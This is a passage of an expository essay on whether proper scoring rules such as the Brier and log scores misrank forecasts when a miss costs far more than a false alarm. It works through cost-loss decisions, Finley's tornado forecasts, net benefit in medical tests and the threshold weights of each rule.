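# Do Proper Scoring Rules Mislead When Some Errors Cost Far More Than Others?

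## What does a proper scoring rule reward?

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Meteorologists developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century to check weather forecasts, and it has since spread to economics, machine learning and public forecasting tournaments. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the tournament Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Critics object that these scores reward accuracy on frequent events where errors do little harm, and barely penalize errors on rare, disastrous ones. Whether the objection holds depends on what the scores measure and how people use the probabilities.

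### Grading a forecast

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster attaches to an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Neither rain nor a dry day would prove that forecast right or wrong. To evaluate forecasts, a scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome.

Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. That makes −ln 0.7, or 0.36, for rain and −ln 0.3, or 1.20, for a dry day. Lower is better on both. (Some authors flip the signs so that higher is better, which changes nothing of substance.)

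| Forecast chance of rain | Brier score if wet | Brier score if dry | Log score if wet | Log score if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Brier and log scores differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit, and if even one event happens that the forecaster gave zero probability, the average becomes infinite. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. MacKay's mathematics department at York runs prediction contests for football tournaments. After it switched to log scores, some players put all their probability on one outcome towards the end and finished on minus infinity, since York's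 version treats higher scores as better.

One forecast shows very little, so evaluators average over many. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten real forecasts of rain. They averaged about 0.095 on the modern score, which is half of Brier's because Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who knew that frequency but could not tell one occasion from another would have done best by answering 30% every time, for an average of 0.21. Answering 20% every time would have scored 0.22.

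### Why honesty pays

Brier was trying to stop forecasters from "playing the system". He observed that under many grading schemes, a forecaster finds it easier to study how different forecasts affect the grade than to study the weather.

Suppose the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, rather than the square of that distance. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% and reports q would expect a penalty of 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q, which simplifies to 0.3 + 0.4q. This is smallest when q is zero, so the forecaster would do best by reporting a 0% chance of rain instead of the 30% they believe.

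Squaring the distance removes the temptation. Let p be the true chance and q the report. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². So:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p − 2pq + q²
= p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p). The other term, (p − q)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best report is the true chance. Nobody knows the true chance, but if p stands for what the forecaster believes, the same algebra gives the penalty they expect. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 30%, 0.22 from reporting 20%, 0.25 from reporting 50% and 0.30 from reporting 0%.

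*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves the same result for the Brier score by setting the slope of the expected score to zero. This method also works for the log score, whose expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p.

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the general idea at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. The misclassification rate, which gives a penalty of 1 when the forecast is on the wrong side of 50% and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper.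 A forecaster who believes 30% expects the same score from reporting 30%, 10% or 49%, so the rule gives them no incentive to report their exact belief.

The term p(1 − p) is the part of the score that comes from the event being uncertain, and it remains even when a forecaster knows the true probabilities. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) includes a proof that such a forecaster still has an expected score above zero, as long as at least one event is uncertain. The term depends on how likely the event is. It is 0.25 for an even chance, 0.09 for a one-in-ten chance and just under 0.005 for a one-in-200 chance. A tiny average score on rare events is therefore no evidence of skill, and comparing scores makes sense only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

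A proper scoring rule also encourages honest forecasts only when forecasters care about their expected score. A prize for first place can give them a reason to misreport. MacKay points out that players in second or third place near the end of a contest have reason to exaggerate, since an honest forecast will probably leave them where they are. MacKay was leading the 2010 World Cup contest with a few games to go, and submitted more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones. A bonus that a weather forecaster receives only for beating a target score distorts forecasts in the same way.

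### Calibration and discrimination

A good average score can come from calibration or discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster says 30%, it rains about 30% of the time. Brier's paper reports 85 forecasts that were badly calibrated, with rain only about half the time when forecasters put the chance at 80% or more. Discrimination is the ability to separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not, whatever numbers the forecaster attaches to them.

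Calibration alone is cheap. Take a hundred days, thirty of them wet. Anna says 30% every day. Anna's forecasts are perfectly calibrated and of no help to anybody deciding which day to carry an umbrella, and the average Brier score is 0.21. Ben sorts the days into two groups, saying 60% on forty of them, of which 24 turn out wet, and 10% on the other sixty, of which six do. Ben is calibrated as well, but the sorting brings the average down to 0.15. Carla sorts the days exactly as Ben does and then overstates the case, saying 90% for the first group and 0% for the second. Carla discriminates as well as Ben and scores 0.192, only slightly better than Anna. (Under the log score Carla's average is infinite, because it rained on six days that Carla had called impossible.)

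In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) showed that every strictly proper score breaks up this way. The expected score equals the score for always quoting the overall frequency, minus a reward for discrimination, plus a penalty for miscalibration. Ben's reward is 0.06, so his expected score is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15. Carla's reward is the same, but she also has a penalty of 0.042 for overconfidence.

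Real forecasts show the same trade-off. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) split the Brier scores of day-ahead solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017 into these parts. Always forecasting the overall frequency of flares, about 30%, would have scored 0.211. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration scored 0.144, because discrimination lowered its score by 0.073 and miscalibration raised it by only 0.006. The Korean Space Weather Agency was almost as well calibrated, with a miscalibration of 0.007, but it was much worse at telling flare days from quiet days. Discrimination lowered its score by only 0.035, to 0.184. A forecast from Trinity College Dublin discriminated better than the Korean one, at 0.052, but its miscalibration of 0.034 left it with a worse score, 0.193. The average score alone doesn't show whether a forecaster's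 weakness is discrimination or calibration.

### From a probability to a decision

Meteorologists have a standard model of how people act on forecasts, called the cost-loss model. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Anders Ångström's 1922 work on weather warnings. In the model, someone facing a possible harmful event can take a precaution that costs C whether or not the event occurs, and prevents a loss of L if it does.

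| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

If the event has probability p, the precaution costs C for certain and doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting has the lower expected cost when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. This ratio is the decision threshold, the probability at which the two choices have the same expected cost.

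When a loss is 200 times the cost of preventing it, the precaution is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 1/200, or 0.5%. Suppose the precaution costs $5,000 and the loss would be $1 million. Doing nothing costs $10,000 on average if the chance of disaster is 1%, which is more than the precaution costs, but only $2,000 if the chance is 0.2%, which is less.

A miss is a failure to act when the event comes, and a false alarm is acting when it does not. Someone who acts before a real disaster also pays C, but would have paid it even with perfect foresight, so Flores and colleagues subtract that cost. A false alarm then costs C and a miss costs L − C. In the example, a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, and someone who acts on repeated forecasts exactly at the threshold should expect 199 false alarms for every disaster averted.

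People tend to treat that as a record of failure. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith retell the fable as a cost-loss problem, where C is the work the villagers abandon to run up the hill and L is the value of the sheep they could lose. They suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

Low thresholds are common in practice. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates of C/L from studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Grumm's *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities* describes a case from December 2008 with an even lower ratio. An institution in central Pennsylvania stood to lose more than $1 million if three to five inches of overnight snow forced it to close. Overtime to keep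 the site clear would cost $3,000 to $4,000, a ratio that Grumm puts at 0.004. The forecast called for that much snow, but only about one inch fell, and the forecaster felt that the forecast had failed. Grumm considers it a good forecast for that user, who had reason to act on a far smaller chance than the roughly 40% that the weather models implied.

Richardson notes that the model assumes people can express the consequences as numbers and that the decision-maker cares only about average expense over the long run. It also assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles. Within those limits, the model explains why a probability is more useful than a plain warning. The orchard owner and the road gritter can each apply their own threshold to the same forecast, and the forecaster doesn't need to know either one.

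### Where propriety stops

If a forecaster always reported the true probability, each of these users would act exactly when acting was worthwhile. That forecaster would also have the best expected score under any proper rule. The forecaster's grade would not depend on how harmful different errors are, and it would not need to, because every user would already be acting correctly on the forecasts.

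Propriety ensures that the true probability gets the best expected score, but actual forecasters are wrong by some amount. Propriety does not determine which of two wrong forecasts is less harmful, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank the two differently even with unlimited data. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's consistency with the forecaster's own judgment from its quality, meaning its match with what happened, and from its value to the people who use it. Propriety concerns consistency, while the costs C and L are part of value.

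The Brier score's penalty for error is (p − q)², so an overestimate and an underestimate of equal size get equal expected scores, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out. In the earlier example of a $5,000 precaution against a $1 million loss, the threshold for acting is 0.5%. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 1%, and one forecaster says 1.8% while another says 0.2%. Each is off by 0.8 percentage points and gets an expected penalty of 0.000064. A client who hears 1.8% takes the precaution, as they would have done on hearing the true chance, but a client who hears 0.2% does nothing and is worse off by $5,000 on average.

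## How can a better score go with worse decisions?

Forecasts with equal scores can lead to very different losses. Critics go further and argue that the forecast with the better score can lead to the worse decision. Meteorologists encountered an early version of this problem in 1884, decades before the first proper scoring rule.

### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. From March to May, usually twice a day, Finley forecast whether conditions favored tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

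| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803 (96.6%). Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, quote a letter to *Science* from the same summer, whose writer observed that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could get a high mark this way.

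The ignoramus would not have warned anyone of a single tornado, though, and Finley's forecasts caught 28 of the 51. Ebert and Milne calculate that this is about 15 times as many as Finley could have expected to catch by issuing 100 tornado forecasts at random. Percentage correct hides this skill because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Finley raised 72 false alarms to catch 28 tornadoes, so his forecasts were better than silence for anyone who thought a miss more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. (For anyone who thought it more than about 117 times as bad, a permanent warning in every district would have been better still.)

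Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences and found that accuracy, another name for percentage correct, was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three.

Finley's case is partly relevant to the Brier score, even though percentage correct is not strictly proper. If "tornado" means 100% and "no tornado" means 0%, every error adds 1 to the total, and the Brier score is the share of forecasts that were wrong. Finley gets 0.034, which is worse than the ignoramus's 0.018. But Finley's forecasts did not deserve that much confidence, since tornadoes followed only 28% of his tornado forecasts and just under 1% of the others. Using those two probabilities in place of 100% and 0% would have scored 0.0153, better than the 0.0179 for giving the overall frequency of 1.8% every time. The Brier score therefore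 reflects Finley's skill once his forecasts are turned into sensible probabilities.

### Two forecasts of a 1% risk

The problem can still arise when forecasters give probabilities. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 1%. Forecaster A puts it at 0.1% and forecaster B puts it at 3%, so A understates the danger tenfold and B overstates it threefold. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for each error depends on its size in percentage points. A ranks higher because its expected score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081, while B's is worse by (0.01 − 0.03)² = 0.0004.

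Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 200, so it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 0.5%. A forecasts 0.1%, so A's client does nothing and has an expected loss of 1% of 200, or 2. B forecasts 3%, so B's client takes the precaution and pays 1. A's client therefore has twice the expected cost of B's, even though A has the better score.

To see where the ranking comes from, take 100 occasions on which the disaster happens once, and add up the scores:

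| | A says 0.1% | B says 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 99 quiet occasions | 0.0001 | 0.0891 |
| Brier score, one disaster | 0.9980 | 0.9409 |
| **Brier total** | **0.9981** | **1.0300** |
| Log score, 99 quiet occasions | 0.10 | 3.02 |
| Log score, one disaster | 6.91 | 3.51 |
| **Log total** | **7.01** | **6.52** |

B's small overstatements of the risk add a total of 0.089 to its Brier penalty, relative to A's, over the 99 occasions when nothing happens. B recovers only 0.057 on the one occasion when disaster strikes. Both forecasters are badly wrong on that occasion and close to the maximum penalty of 1, so A's penalty is only slightly larger than B's, even though A had all but dismissed the danger. B's overstatements led to no wrong decisions, because the client should have taken the precaution every time.

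The penalty also doesn't depend on how large an error is relative to the risk. A forecast of 49.1% when the chance is 50% receives the same penalty, 0.000081, as a forecast of 0.1% when the chance is 1%. The first error reduces the client's estimate of their expected loss by less than 2%, while the second reduces it by 90%.

The log score ranks B first. B's excess over a perfect forecaster is about 0.0092 and A's is about 0.0141, because the log score penalizes A so heavily on the day of the disaster. But the log score can also misrank forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose the precaution prevents a loss of only 50. The threshold rises to 2%, so the true chance of 1% no longer justifies the expense. A's client does nothing and expects to lose 0.5, while B's client still pays 1. A's forecast now leads to the better decision, but the log score still ranks B first.

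| Loss that a precaution costing 1 prevents | Decision threshold | Expected cost to A's client | Expected cost to B's client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 2 | 1 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

B's client does better when the loss is between 100 and 1,000, and A's client does better when it is between about 33 and 100. Outside those ranges the two clients make the same choice. The forecasts, the true probability and both scores are the same in every row, so neither score is enough to pick the better forecaster for each of these clients. The two rules rank the forecasters differently because they give different weights to errors at different decision thresholds.

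### Net benefit

A client who knows the relevant costs can use them to grade the forecasts directly. The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested a way to do this in November 1884, in response to Finley. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* sets out the calculation, which adds a profit for each true positive (a case where someone acted and the event happened), subtracts a loss for each false positive, and divides the total by the number of cases. Murphy thinks Peirce's proposal may have been the first mathematical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth.

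Dividing Peirce's figure by the profit on a true positive gives net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced to medicine in 2006 as part of a method called decision curve analysis. If t is the decision threshold and n is the number of cases:

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is the odds of the threshold. At a threshold of 5% it is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so 19 false positives cancel out one true positive. With a threshold of C/L, the odds are C/(L − C), which is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, so this is the cost-loss model in other units.

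In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare net benefit to a wine importer's profit. The importer earns dollars and spends euros, and needs an exchange rate to subtract one from the other. In net benefit, true positives are the income, false positives are the spending, and the threshold sets the exchange rate. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 sick patients in every 100 without treating anybody needlessly. Never acting has a net benefit of zero, and a rule that does more harm than good has a negative one.

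When the loss is 200, A's client never acts, so A's net benefit is zero. B's client always acts, so B's net benefit is 0.01 − 0.99/199, or about 0.005. When the loss is 50, B's net benefit is 0.01 − 0.99/49, or about −0.010, and A's is still zero. Net benefit is higher for the right forecaster both times, but calculating it requires a threshold, and it depends only on which side of the threshold each forecast falls. At a threshold of 0.5%, a forecaster who said 99% would get the same net benefit as B.

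### Two tests and four models

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) uses net benefit to argue that doctors should not choose tests by their Brier scores. Its main example is surgery to remove lymph nodes near a cancer. The operation is fairly harmless, but if the cancer has spread to the nodes, failing to remove them lets it return. Operating whenever the risk of spread is at least 5% would mean treating a miss as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

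In the example, the cancer has spread in 20% of patients. One test has a sensitivity of 50%, meaning that it detects half of the patients whose cancer has spread, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it clears 95% of the others. The second test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. Among 1,000 patients, the more specific test misses 100 cases and raises 40 false alarms, while the more sensitive test misses 10 and raises 400.

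If a positive result means 100% and a negative result means 0%, the Brier score is the error rate, as it was for Finley. The specific test makes 140 errors and scores 0.14, while the sensitive test makes 410 and scores 0.41. But at the 5% threshold the sensitive test has the higher net benefit, 0.190 − 0.400/19 = 0.1689, compared with 0.100 − 0.040/19 = 0.0979 for the specific test. Its 360 extra false alarms do about as much harm as 19 misses, but it finds 90 more patients.

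(The formula printed in the paper uses true and false positive rates, which are shares of the sick and of the healthy separately. That would give 0.497 and 0.924. The published results come from shares of all patients, as in the formula that Vickers and colleagues give.)

Assel and colleagues also compared four models that predict each patient's probability of disease. The models rank patients identically, but only one is calibrated. The others shift every prediction up or down.

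| | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.2000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 0.8000 | 0.1579 | 0.1111 | 0 |
| Specific test | 0.1400 | 0.0979 | 0.0956 | 0.0900 |
| Sensitive test | 0.4100 | 0.1689 | 0.1456 | 0.0900 |
| Calibrated model | 0.1386 | 0.1595 | 0.1236 | 0.0716 |
| Model that overestimates | 0.1708 | 0.1583 | 0.1160 | 0.0423 |
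| Model that underestimates | 0.1540 | 0.1483 | 0.0986 | 0.0413 |
| Model that severely underestimates | 0.1760 | 0.0921 | 0.0372 | 0.0076 |

The overestimating model multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.7, and the underestimating model divides them by the same factor. A patient whose true risk is 10% gets a prediction of 23% from the first and 4% from the second, so at a 5% threshold only the first prediction leads to treatment. The underestimating model has the better Brier score, but its net benefit is lower at all three thresholds. At 5%, its net benefit is also lower than that of treating everybody, a policy with a very poor Brier score of 0.80.

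Assel and colleagues cite a similar result from a study of real tests for Zika infection. A test with 81% sensitivity and 58% specificity had a much worse Brier score than one with 29% sensitivity and 97% specificity, even though the second test misses most infections.

The ranking goes wrong when the more harmful kind of error is also the kind with fewer chances to occur. That is common with disasters, but it can happen with frequent events too. In another of their examples, 70% of patients have the disease and unnecessary treatment is very harmful, so the treatment threshold is 80%. The more sensitive of two tests has the better Brier score (0.109 versus 0.121, where lower is better), but the more specific one has the higher net benefit (0.44 versus 0.39).

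### What the calibrated model shows

The same table can be used to reply to the critics, because the calibrated model has both the best Brier score of the four and the highest net benefit at every threshold shown. This fits the cost-loss model, which implies that shifting predictions away from the truth can't improve decisions. A hospital that can correct a model's calibration doesn't have to choose between a good Brier score and good decisions.

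In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) recalibrated a real model for diagnosing ovarian cancer. Among 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than the model had predicted. After recalibration, every strictly proper measure improved and net benefit improved or stayed the same, but the percentage of women classified correctly at the recommended 10% threshold fell.

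The reply is weaker for the two tests, because they contain different information and recalibration can't turn one into the other. Assel and colleagues repeated the comparison with calibrated probabilities. The chance that the cancer has spread is then 71% after a positive result on the specific test and 12% after a negative one. For the sensitive test, the chances are 32% and 2%. The specific test still has the better Brier score, but by a much smaller margin (0.1169 against 0.1386).

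Calibration also narrows the gap in net benefit. A patient who tests negative on the specific test still has a 12% risk, which is above the 5% threshold for treatment. A doctor who understood this would treat everybody, whatever the test showed, and would get a net benefit of 0.1579 instead of 0.0979. Most of the sensitive test's advantage in the original comparison therefore came from reading a negative result on the specific test as proof of health. But the sensitive test's net benefit is still higher, at 0.1689, and the Brier score still ranks the tests the wrong way round for this decision.

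The calibrated model and the calibrated sensitive test have the same Brier score to four decimal places, 0.1386, yet the test has the higher net benefit at 5%, 10% and 20%. The model offsets this in the Brier score with higher net benefit at thresholds above 32%, where even a positive test result would not justify treatment. Those thresholds are irrelevant to a surgeon deciding whether to remove lymph nodes. Flores and colleagues would answer this criticism by averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%.

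Assel and colleagues use the Brier score in the early stages of building a model, and object only to using it to decide whether doctors should adopt a test or which of two tests is better. Similarly, Van Calster and colleagues consider the Brier score useful for comparing models on the same data, but say that no purely statistical measure can show that a model should be used in practice.

### When skill on rare events hardly counts

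Averaging over many questions creates a related problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who gives those frequencies as probabilities scores 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second, averaging about 0.149.

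One forecaster learns to predict every rare event perfectly but gets no better at the coin flips. The score on the rare events falls to zero, and the average falls to 0.125. Another forecaster learns nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips, which gives a better average of about 0.099. Perfect foresight improves the score by at most 0.0475 per question on events this rare, and by less on rarer ones.

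Paleka and colleagues also say that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for being unable to tell 40% chances from 60% chances, but their own numbers don't quite support this. Sorting coin flips into 40% and 60% chances improves the score by only 0.01 per question, and perfectly foreseeing the 5% events improves it by more. With equal numbers of questions, the claim holds only for events rarer than about 1%. The winning forecaster in their example has to sort the coin flips much better, into chances of roughly 18% and 82%. If those forecasts are calibrated, the two forecasters' log scores are almost equal, at 0.35 for the one who foresees the rare events and 0.34 for the other.

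Whether the Brier score ranks the two forecasters wrongly depends on how large a loss each event would cause. Suppose that a precaution costs 1 on every question, each rare event would cause a loss of 200, and each coin flip a loss of 2. A client who is told 5% for every rare event will take all 50 precautions. Perfect foresight would reduce that to 2.5 on average, saving 47.5. Sorting the coin flips into 18% and 82% chances saves about 16, so the forecaster with the worse Brier score saves the client about three times as much. But if each rare event would also cause a loss of only 2, a client who is told 5% takes no precautions and expects to lose 5 in total. Perfect foresight then saves only 2.5, so the coin-flip forecaster is more useful and the Brier score ranks the two correctly.

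## Which costs does each scoring rule assume?

The Brier and log scores each equal a weighted sum of the losses that people with different decision thresholds would suffer by acting on the forecasts, even though neither formula contains costs. The two rules weight those people differently, and the weights show which costs each rule assumes.

### A loss for every threshold

Consider a person with decision threshold c, who takes a precaution when the forecast is above c and does nothing otherwise. In the cost-loss model, a false alarm costs this person C and a miss costs L − C. Dividing both by L gives c and 1 − c, because the threshold is C/L. Statisticians call the result the elementary loss:

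| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast above c | 0 | c |
| Forecast at or below c | 1 − c | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5%, for instance, a false alarm costs 0.005 and a miss costs 0.995. Net benefit expresses the average elementary loss in different units. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals the share of cases in which the event happens, minus that loss divided by 1 − c. In the lymph node example, the sensitive test has an average elementary loss of 0.0295 at the 5% threshold, so its net benefit is 0.2 − 0.0295/0.95 = 0.1689.

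Like the misclassification rate, each elementary loss is proper but not strictly proper. But adding up elementary losses over all thresholds can produce a strictly proper rule, and a theorem shows that every regular proper rule for yes-or-no events has this form:

Score = ∫₀¹ w(c) × (elementary loss at threshold c) dc

Here w(c) is a nonnegative threshold weight that determines how much the rule counts errors that matter at threshold c. If w(c) is positive at every threshold, the rule is strictly proper. The word "regular" excludes only odd rules, such as those that give an infinite penalty whatever the forecast.

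Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a version of the theorem for smooth rules in 1966, and Savage published a related one in 1971. Schervish proved a more general version in 1989 and recognized that the sum runs over yes-or-no decisions with different cost ratios. In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (2005), Buja, Stuetzle and Shen used the weights to compare common rules and design new ones. In *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Reid and Williamson loosely compare the theorem to Fourier analysis, which breaks a complicated signal into simple waves.

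The forecast affects an elementary loss only by being above or below the threshold, so an evaluator doesn't need to see the forecast itself. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this and the theorem to estimate proper scores from yes-or-no answers. To estimate the Brier score, an evaluator could pick a random threshold for each case, ask whether the forecast is above it, and record twice the elementary loss. Over many cases, the average would approach the Brier score.

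### The weights of the Brier and log scores

Suppose a forecaster says q and the event does not happen. Everyone with a threshold below q has taken a needless precaution, at a cost of c each. If the event does happen, everyone with a threshold of q or more has missed it, at a cost of 1 − c each. With a constant weight of 2, the totals are:

No event: ∫₀^q 2c dc = q²
Event: ∫_q^1 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²

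These are the two halves of the Brier score, so its threshold weight is 2 everywhere.

Some papers leave out the factor of two. Buja and colleagues list the weight as 1, and Flores and colleagues describe the Brier score as the average loss over uniformly distributed thresholds. Without the factor, the average loss is only half the Brier score. For example, if an event happens after a forecast of 0%, the elementary loss is 1 − c at every threshold c, which averages 0.5, but the Brier score is 1. Leaving out the factor doesn't change how the Brier score ranks forecasters, but it halves the Brier weights in any comparison with the log score.

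The log score's weight is 1/(c(1 − c)). The same two sums then become:

No event: ∫₀^q 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − q)
Event: ∫_q^1 1/c dc = −ln q

This weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 1,001 at 0.1%. It keeps growing as the threshold approaches zero, and its total over all thresholds is infinite. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that happens has misled people with every threshold, however low, and so gets an infinite penalty.

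| Decision threshold | Loss as a multiple of the precaution's cost | Brier weight | Share of all Brier weight | Log weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.09% | 2.30 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.9% | 2.31 |
| 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 0.18 | 9% | 2.40 |
| 10% to 50% | 2 to 10 | 0.80 | 40% | 2.20 |
| 50% to 100% | 1 to 2 | 1.00 | 50% | infinite |

The Brier score weights each band of thresholds in proportion to its width in percentage points, so thresholds from 10% to 50% get 44 times as much weight as those from 0.1% to 1%. The log score gives these two bands almost equal weight. The clearest evidence for the critics' complaint about the Brier score is that it gives only 1% of the weight to people who would act on a risk of less than 1%.

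The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that the log score treats small differences between small probabilities as very serious, and a mistaken forecast of zero as "an unforgivable sin". Whether that is a fault depends on the decision. The difference between 0.1% and 1% doesn't matter when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it can matter a great deal when a disaster would cost 200 times as much as preventing it.

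Both rules are also symmetric, giving thresholds of c and 1 − c the same weight. Half of the Brier score's weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. The log score gives thresholds between 99% and 99.9% as much weight as those between 0.1% and 1%, even though few people would wait until they were 99% sure of a disaster before guarding against it.

The misclassification rate puts all its weight on a threshold of 50%. Boosting, a method for training classifiers, uses a loss that corresponds to the weight 1/(c(1 − c))^(3/2), which emphasizes thresholds near 0% and 100% even more than the log score does.

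AUC, a popular measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happens has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it doesn't. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes how David Hand showed that AUC, like proper scoring rules, averages losses over thresholds when forecasts are calibrated, and explains that AUC's weights on those thresholds come from the forecasts themselves. Two forecasters can therefore face different assumed costs on the same questions.

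### Where A and B lose points

The theorem also shows when an inaccurate forecast does harm. Let p be the true chance, q the forecast, and c someone's decision threshold. If p and q are on the same side of c, that person makes the right decision and the error does no harm. If c lies between p and q, that person makes the wrong decision.

Suppose q is below c and p is above it. The person does nothing and has an expected elementary loss of p(1 − c). Acting would have had an expected loss of (1 − p)c. The difference is:

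p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c

If q is above c and p is below it, the person acts needlessly, and the same subtraction gives c − p. Either way, the extra loss is the distance between the true chance and the threshold. Adding this up over everyone whom the forecast misleads gives:

Excess expected score = ∫ |p − c| w(c) dc, taken between q and p

With a weight of 2, this equals (p − q)², the Brier score's penalty for error.

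Forecaster A said 0.1% and forecaster B said 3% when the true chance was 1%. A misleads people with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, and B misleads those with thresholds between 1% and 3%. On a graph of |p − c| against the threshold c, A's errors form a triangle 0.009 wide and 0.009 high, and B's form one 0.02 wide and 0.02 high. Doubling each triangle's area gives the two Brier penalties from the earlier comparison.

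The log score reverses the ranking because it gives more weight to A's band of thresholds than to B's:

| | A says 0.1% | B says 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at which clients decide wrongly | 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 3% |
| Brier weight on those thresholds | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| Excess Brier score | 0.000081 | 0.000400 |
| Log weight on those thresholds | 2.31 | 1.12 |
| Excess log score | 0.0141 | 0.0092 |

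The Brier score's heavy weight on thresholds above 10% doesn't affect this comparison, because neither forecast misleads anyone at those thresholds. They matter when an evaluator averages scores across many questions. Errors on the coin flips in Paleka and colleagues' example fall in the heavily weighted middle of the scale, while errors about rare events mostly fall near the bottom.

### The size of the stakes

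Dividing by L removed the size of the loss from the calculation. A person who can spend $5,000 to prevent a $1 million loss has a threshold of 0.5%, and so does a person who can spend $5 to prevent a $1,000 loss. Their elementary losses are identical, although a miss is 1,000 times as expensive for the first person.

The division also distorts comparisons between thresholds. Here are the extra losses that A and B cause two clients, each of whom can take a precaution costing 1:

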